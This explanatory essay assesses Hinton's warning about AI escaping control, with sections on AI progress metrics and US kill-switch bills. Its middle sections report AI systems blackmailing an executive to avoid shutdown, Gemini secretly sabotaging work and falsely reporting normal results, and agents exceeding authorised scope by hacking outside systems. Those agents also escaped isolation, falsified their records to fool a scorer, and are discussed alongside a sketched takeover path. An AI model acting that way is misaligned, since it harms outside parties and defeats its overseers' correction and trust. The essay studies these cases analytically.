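The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known version of this objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thought it made no sense to imagine that a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity would cause a catastrophe by misreading a simple request, because working out what people mean is part of being intelligent. The objection succeeds against the first half of the carbon dioxide example, and Hinton concedes this in the second half. Even today's chatbots interpret such a request correctly, answering a question about how to cut carbon dioxide with suggestions about power stations and heat pumps.

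Hinton replies that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it. He told The Atlantic that present systems are mainly concerned with the goal they have. He had said something similar in July 2025, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, where he said the only hope was a superintelligence that is "benevolent, that doesn't want to get rid of people."

The logic of this argument is hard to fault. A con artist understands what the victim wants. Tax advisers often know what legislators intended and still help their clients get around it. Most people know that evolution gave them a sex drive because it led to children, yet they use contraception without thinking they have misunderstood anything.

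But the reply is ambiguous, because "the goal" could mean either the words people used or what they meant by them. If an AI mainly cares about what people intended, then understanding them does make it safer, since nobody who asks for less carbon dioxide intends for people to die. Companies train their models partly on people's ratings of the answers, and people prefer answers that do what they meant. That should push a model towards caring about intentions, or at least towards acting as though it did. Hinton's reply establishes that an AI could understand what people intend and not care, but only evidence can settle whether real AIs are like that.

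There is also a proposal for making the understanding count. Russell and his colleagues want to build machines that are unsure what people want and treat being switched off as information about it. Suppose that an agent thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 10% chance of being worth −40. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5

If it lets a well-informed person stop the plan when the plan is bad, the bad case is worth 0 instead of −40, and the expected value is

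0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

So the agent does better by leaving the off switch alone, even though its plan looked good. The calculation assumes that the person judges correctly and, more importantly, that the agent values what people value. An agent that counts only carbon dioxide gains nothing from being corrected. Russell's proposal is therefore one way to design the caring AI that Hinton hopes for, and doesn't show that such an AI is unnecessary.

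### Blackmail in a fictional company

According to Ma, Hinton also mentioned that AIs had tried to blackmail a human researcher who seemed to threaten their task. This almost certainly refers to tests that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which the victim was fictional.

In the best-known version, described by VentureBeat, Claude read a company's emails and learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and that the company would shut Claude down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude threatened to send details of the affair to several people, including the board, unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers then gave other companies' models the same test. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a harsher variant, the models could let the executive die by cancelling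 an emergency alert. Anthropic itself called that setup "extremely contrived".

This looks like Omohundro's survival drive. In one run, quoted by LawAI, GPT-4.5's reasoning began with the "imminent threat of termination to my existence". But the scenario gave the model a threat, a secret and a deadline, and few other options. In a remark reposted by Willison (2026), a member of Anthropic's alignment team later said that the point had been to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The rates are real, but they measure what models did in a scenario researchers had built to limit their choices, and don't indicate how often anything similar happens when models are used at work.

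Anthropic's later explanation of the behaviour also differs considerably from Hinton's. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes it mostly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, so when Claude acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it treated the situation as the opening of a story and continued it as science fiction often does. Two findings support this explanation: Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name, and in one experiment, extra training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

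Blackmail can do as much damage when an AI is imitating bad stories as when it has worked out for itself that blackmail is useful. Better training material might stop the imitation, but an AI that had reasoned its way to blackmail could easily do so again as its planning improved.

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on this family of tests. The score means little for the first of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on very similar dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a slightly older model with the same training, also came close to zero on blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples of AIs simply refusing to misbehave, its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when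 the examples also explained the reasons for refusing.

Newer simulations have found other problems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that it was working on an experiment it had already objected to, because the experiment would stop another model from reporting on itself. Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, and in one of these it reported that everything had gone normally. It interfered openly in eight more. Ten of the other eleven models never secretly sabotaged the work, and the eleventh did so once.

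With so few runs, Gemini's true rate in this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. The researchers were also looking for failures, and in 12 of the runs Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Still, the case challenges the idea that caring is enough, because an AI can apparently deceive people when it cares about something they have decided to override. Gemini's written reasons were about the other model's welfare. It wasn't protecting itself or finishing its task, so neither of Hinton's mechanisms explains what it did.

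### Anthropic's models on the open internet

Incidents on real systems are better evidence than stories about an invented executive. On July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The company found a fourth in August, and a search of about 481 million records then turned up nothing else as serious. In each case, Anthropic had given Claude a hacking exercise with an invented target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

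The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5. To make progress on its exercise, the model set out to publish harmful software in a public library that programmers download from. It needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, which cost money. It looked for payment details and cryptocurrency, and when that failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the software, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

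Nobody had told Mythos 5 to look for money, so these were subgoals. But each one served the next step, and Mythos 5 dropped the search once it found another way. Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise in any of the incidents, no attempt to hide what had happened and no cooperation between agents. There was no sign that Claude was collecting power for later use.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 understood what it was doing. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. In September it withdrew that account and instead cited "biased reasoning" and recklessness. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record, changing the evidence to make it more obvious that the systems were real. The model became more likely to admit that it might do harm, but it mostly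 carried on unless the proof was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

People would call this motivated reasoning, and it weakens Pinker's objection in a way Hinton's reply doesn't mention. The objection assumes that a clever system first understands its situation and then acts. Mythos 5 was clever enough to understand, but it seems to have read the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

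The other two incidents that Anthropic has studied closely look more like carelessness. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. In reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so people's wishes did have some effect on its behaviour. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its surroundings as real. It may have stopped by chance, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

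Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so 30% may overstate how often they would do so on real systems. These figures are Anthropic's assessment of its own models. METR has signed an agreement to investigate the incidents independently.

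### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack by OpenAI's agents is the closest match to what Hinton described. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed it from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into one program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible to solve that way.

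OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On July 8 an agent that had been given an impossible exercise found a way to leave messages where others would see them, and asked for help. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any exercise, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI dates the break-in to July 11 to 13 and noticed suspicious activity on July 19.

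The investigators had an AI sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
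| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row shows a small-scale example of the drive for resources that Omohundro described, since two thirds of the agents sought access that might be useful.

LeCun's comment that the agents did exactly what they were asked to do is wrong on an important point. Their instructions made clear that they should use only the specified weakness, and their reasoning often acknowledged this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. They understood what people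 wanted and mostly ignored it, as Hinton's reply says an AI might.

Some agents showed traces of concern. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher to ask for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. A third held back from shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines, although it carried on with the attack. In the formula above, *h* was more than zero but seldom large enough to change what the agents did.

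Hinton's account, at least as Ma paraphrases it, needs correcting where it says that the agents conspired to deceive human researchers. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contain falsified entries. But wherever the agents explained why they wanted to tamper with the records, their aim was to fool the automated scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because people read the same records.

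Contrary to the popular picture of AI, several agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from the result. Omohundro's theory can partly explain this. In the theory, staying on is only a means to an end, so an agent that expects to fail anyway has little reason to protect itself. One agent reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" and that a sacrifice was therefore rational. The theory doesn't explain why such an agent would help the others. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could be the reason, but the investigators didn't have the scope to check.

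It is uncertain how far the episode applies to other AI systems. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The exercises were also about hacking. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, though they found that it was often unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They didn't have time to check the sorting behind the table in detail. The main facts, such as the size of the message board and the attack itself, don't depend on that sorting.

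Writing only for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) drew a more alarming conclusion than the one in the joint report. She said she had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. To go the rest of the way, she wrote, agents could keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, draw newer models into it and weaken the systems that look for them, until the company depended on them for most of its work.

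Every step in that sequence is a subgoal of the kind Omohundro described, but the investigators reported no agent planning anything like it in July. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they harmed companies' computers, which is much less serious than getting rid of people. Nobody knows how far away a takeover is, so it is also hard to say what being halfway there means. Cotra's narrower point is more convincing. The agents made little effort to hide from people because they were focused on hiding from a scorer, and she thinks they could easily have made more.

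## How fast is AI advancing?

Hinton gave Congress about a year because AI had begun to design better AI, and researchers can partly measure whether that is speeding up progress. When he spoke, the public evidence showed that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but there was little evidence on whether AI itself was the cause. METR and OpenAI published the most direct evidence in November.

### How long a task can AI complete?

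For its best-known measure, the time horizon, METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert takes to do it. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

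METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and that agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon still can't do everything a person does in two hours. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

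The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to a January update by METR (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the current doubling time as about four months. It attributes this figure to METR's original graph, but that doesn't match METR's own account, so the figure probably describes the recent pace.

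If the doubling time is *d* months, a year multiplies the length of task by

2^(12/*d*)

The table applies this to a model that starts with a horizon of 16 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year | Time to reach 1,024 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | About 53 hours | 42 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 128 hours | 24 months |
| 2 months | 64 times | 1,024 hours | 12 months |

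The doubling times of seven and four months were measured, while the two-month figure illustrates what would happen if the recent pace doubled. The starting point is also illustrative. METR said in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the best models may already have been well past that. The target of 1,024 hours is about half a working year, perhaps enough for a small research project.

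If the recent trend continued, AI would need about two years to go from two-day tasks to half-year projects. It would take one year only if progress were twice as fast.

The measurements alone are too rough to settle that. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. The upper limit of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, a gap equal to almost five months of progress if the doubling time is four months.

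### The speed-up before the briefing

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure from Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, arrived at about the same time. Developers improve them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked.

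In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. One explanation is that developers have not trained models much for such conditions, which would mean the faster progress doesn't extend to every kind of work.

An industry's total revenue growth can also speed up when no single company's does. Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10 times. Total growth sped up largely because Anthropic had come to account for more of the revenue.

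### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Researchers need to look inside a company to find out whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit, did so from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

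METR concluded on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

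METR guessed that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. These findings are the most relevant to Hinton's deadline and the hardest for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI and the analysis of bottlenecks.

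METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had cut something, and it did so. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has an informed but uncertain opinion from an independent group, which is much stronger evidence than a company's word but much weaker than published data.

Some of the evidence about the pace of AI progress comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone would be consistent with Claude Mythos being a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise staying the same, but that the internal models rule this out.

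The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a better alternative in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so the industry's leading edge isn't moving four times as fast as it used to. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

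METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it disagrees about what is keeping the pace up now, and its evidence for that is not public. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits nostalgebraist's explanation fairly well. However, METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other companies do, which would make comparing companies misleading. In 2027, Anthropic's progress should stay fast but steady if the cause is a late start on reinforcement learning, and should get faster still if AI is increasingly improving AI.

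### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, not from extra computing power or other inputs.

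In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

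In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because expectations count under the policy, Anthropic could meet the threshold without conceding that its research had already doubled in speed. Cotra, who took no part in her colleagues' assessment and hadn't seen the redacted parts, thinks the research had already doubled in speed.

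A company about to sell shares has a reason to make its progress look fast, and also to disclose every conceivable risk, because investors can sue over one it left out. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic's management took the possibility of a further speed-up seriously, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22 OpenAI published a record of pretraining loss, measured on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower number is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

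overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

OpenAI's record covers 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures, excluding the one for an internal model. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. At the newer rate, it would drop from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the older rate, the same drops would take roughly three and four years.

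This may be weaker evidence for a short deadline than it looks. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, progress that should have been spread over 2024 and 2025 would have arrived in a few months.

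OpenAI's figures give this some support. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, which would have taken more than three and a half years at the older rate, yet the two models came out less than a year apart. OpenAI's later models up to the end of 2025 therefore probably improved very little on GPT-4 by this measure. The sevenfold increase comes from comparing a burst of progress with a slump, which alone is not enough reason to expect it to continue for long.

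Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Lorica (2026) illustrates this omission in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* with GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

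The measures also disagree in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, while the Epoch index and a similar one that METR uses did not. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone confirms this explanation or finds another, a sevenfold improvement in loss can't be counted as a sevenfold improvement in what AI can do.

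### Work that is hard to check

Most of these measures use tasks with a definite right answer. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so the measures may exaggerate progress on everything else. In November METR added much longer tasks to its suite, along with more open-ended ones, some of which require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One task was to design a new test for AI models, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

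Designing useful tests is a large part of AI research, so that failure matters more here than the philosophy does. A company can automate most of its coding and still need people to decide what is worth trying.

Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

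The best agent still falls short on most projects. But a sixteenfold rise in about a year suggests that AI is improving at more than puzzles. AI still does much worse on real work than on tidy tasks, but the gap is closing quickly, at least for projects that a client can describe in advance.

### Can more AI researchers make up for scarce computers?

Faster coding doesn't translate directly into faster progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra estimates how much help AI must already be giving for METR's figure to be right. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If the total has doubled in speed without extra computing power, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 times. She then assumes that research labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*, matter equally:

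pace of algorithmic progress = √(*L* × *C*)

With *C* fixed, a pace 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises the estimate to about 10 times. That is close to Anthropic staff's informal estimate of roughly 12 times for themselves.

An earlier estimate, by Kwa (2026) in July, was more cautious. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and used a productivity model to conclude that AI coding agents had made the company's researchers at least twice as productive. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with him.

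Under Cotra's formula, ten times the labour has roughly tripled the pace of algorithmic progress but only doubled progress overall. Doubling the algorithmic pace again on the same computers would take four times as much labour, or about 40 times the original amount. People could never supply that much, though copies of an AI model might. If experiments matter more than Cotra assumes, even 40 times the labour wouldn't be enough. METR (2026) also cautioned in July that agents might solve many textbook research problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use.

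### Forecasts for 2027 and after

METR's assessment changed some forecasts abruptly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Six weeks earlier Kokotajlo, a co-author, had told senators that full automation of AI research had about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

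Their methods gave dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. Several extrapolate from Anthropic's own data, and METR's report was the biggest influence on the forecast, so the methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasters also admitted that they had written quickly and might have made mistakes. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4% for so much acceleration by November.

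Other well-informed people had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Hugging Face investigation, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's figure didn't surprise Mowshowitz. LeCun and Narayanan expect more gradual progress, but neither seems to have given a date for it, which makes their view harder to disprove.

### Is a year plausible?

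METR estimates how fast AI is advancing, but a deadline also depends on how far it has to go. The table shows how long it would be until AI does all of its own research, for different speeds and distances. The first three speeds span METR's range. The distances are invented, and so is the last column, in which the pace starts at twice the old rate and doubles every year.

| Distance at the old pace | 1.3 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 2 times, doubling yearly |
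| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months | 9 months |
| 4 years | 37 months | 24 months | 16 months | 15 months |
| 8 years | 74 months | 48 months | 32 months | 23 months |

Hinton's estimate of about a year is reasonable for someone who thought in 2025 that automated AI research was about two years away, but too short for someone who thought it was eight years away, even if the pace of progress keeps doubling. No test measures how far away automated AI research is, or identifies the point at which people would lose the ability to correct an AI system. That point might come before full automation, after it or never.

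The evidence that AI progress is accelerating is fairly strong for well-specified tasks. AI's help is a likely cause at Anthropic, though outsiders can't verify how much of the speed-up it explains. This evidence supports Hinton's reason for hurrying better than the public evidence did in September, but it doesn't establish that a threshold is one year away. There is now less reason to confidently rule one out, because most of the recent surprises at Anthropic have been progress that was faster than expected.

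## Could Congress act within a year?

By December 5, 2026, 80 days into Hinton's year, Congress hadn't enacted any limit on advanced AI. Members had several rival plans to consider, most with sponsors from both parties. In November, voters gave control of both chambers to the Democrats, who had shown more interest in regulating AI, but the new majority doesn't take over until January. Its bills will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has called the danger a hoax.

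### Kennedy's kill switch

*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of September 16 that John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would seek unanimous consent that day for a bill requiring a kill switch in advanced AI models. Under this procedure, the Senate passes a bill without a vote unless a single senator objects. Kennedy didn't know whether anyone would. He thought his was the only AI bill with a chance in the near term. He ruled out a broader bill before the midterm elections and seemed to say that one was probably impossible in the lame-duck session too, though his remark was slightly ambiguous.

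Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected on the day of Hinton's briefing. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) reported the news that evening, and Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) also places the clash on Wednesday night.

Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange. Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would apply to anyone selling an advanced model in the United States and would let the company decide when to press the button. Kennedy's worst case was a model recursively improving itself until humans could no longer control it, which is close to Hinton's reason for wanting Congress to act quickly. Hinton doubted that such a switch would work for long.

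Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that analyses prescriptions. The next day he told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy". He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy turned it down because another study could mean more delay.

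A better definition would deal with the prescription example, since a bill can be written to cover only the largest developers. Paul's complaint about procedure is harder to answer, because unanimous consent skips the hearings and amendments in which senators would normally find that kind of flaw. But Kennedy had little chance of getting a hearing. He told Fox News there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything".

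Paul's objection probably delayed Hinton's side very little. The House would have had to pass the bill too, and Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Speaker Johnson had already signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the election.

A switch also helps only if someone knows to use it. Had Kennedy's bill been law in July, OpenAI would have had a switch, but the company took about a week to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

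### What the rival bills would do

The House has its own kill-switch bill, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked for prudent policymaking. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to Rep. Lieu's office (2026) in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

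Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a qualifying model, and that defying a shutdown order could cost them $20 million a day. Paul's worry about doctors therefore doesn't apply. At $20 million a day, a company right on the threshold would lose a year's revenue from the model in 25 days, but a much larger company could hold out for longer.

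The descriptions differ on when the department could step in. Lieu's office says it could act against systems that "could cause catastrophic harm", while Tom's Hardware says it could act when a deployed model causes such harm. Under the second version, the department would act too late to prevent the danger Hinton describes. That version might also not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents involved were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

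Supporters say the bill would be good for business. Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, said in a statement released by Rep. Lieu's office, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects that developers who can stop their agents will win customers who wouldn't otherwise trust them with important work.

In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced models. The tests in their 2025 bill could serve as the "trial" in Hinton's comparison with medicines. On September 15 they asked congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, which Solender obtained, they argued that swarms of agents hacking into real systems had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

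A third Senate plan had the most powerful sponsors: Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They hadn't published a draft, so the known details came from people close to the talks. In *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, Reuters (2026) cited a Senate aide and a lobbyist who described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could also stop an unsafe model, and that the bill would override state AI laws.

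With the power to block a model, this plan would be more like drug approval than Hawley and Blumenthal's tests are. Its scope may have been narrower, though. Cruz publicly described the aim as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which leaves out an AI that escapes human control.

The broadest bipartisan bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to Roll Call, it would make large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, including information on whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan said the bill should "just be the start". She also said it would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could watch, instead of in the national security agencies.

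| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement | Support and opposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | A kill switch that the company controls | Paul objected |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Ability to shut a model down, on government orders if necessary | The AI Policy Network supports it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department tests of advanced AI | The White House prefers voluntary reviews |
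| Unpublished Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | A duty of care, with power to block unsafe models | OpenAI supported the talks; Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Published safety frameworks | The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, praised Trahan's work; some Democrats and safety groups object to overriding state laws |

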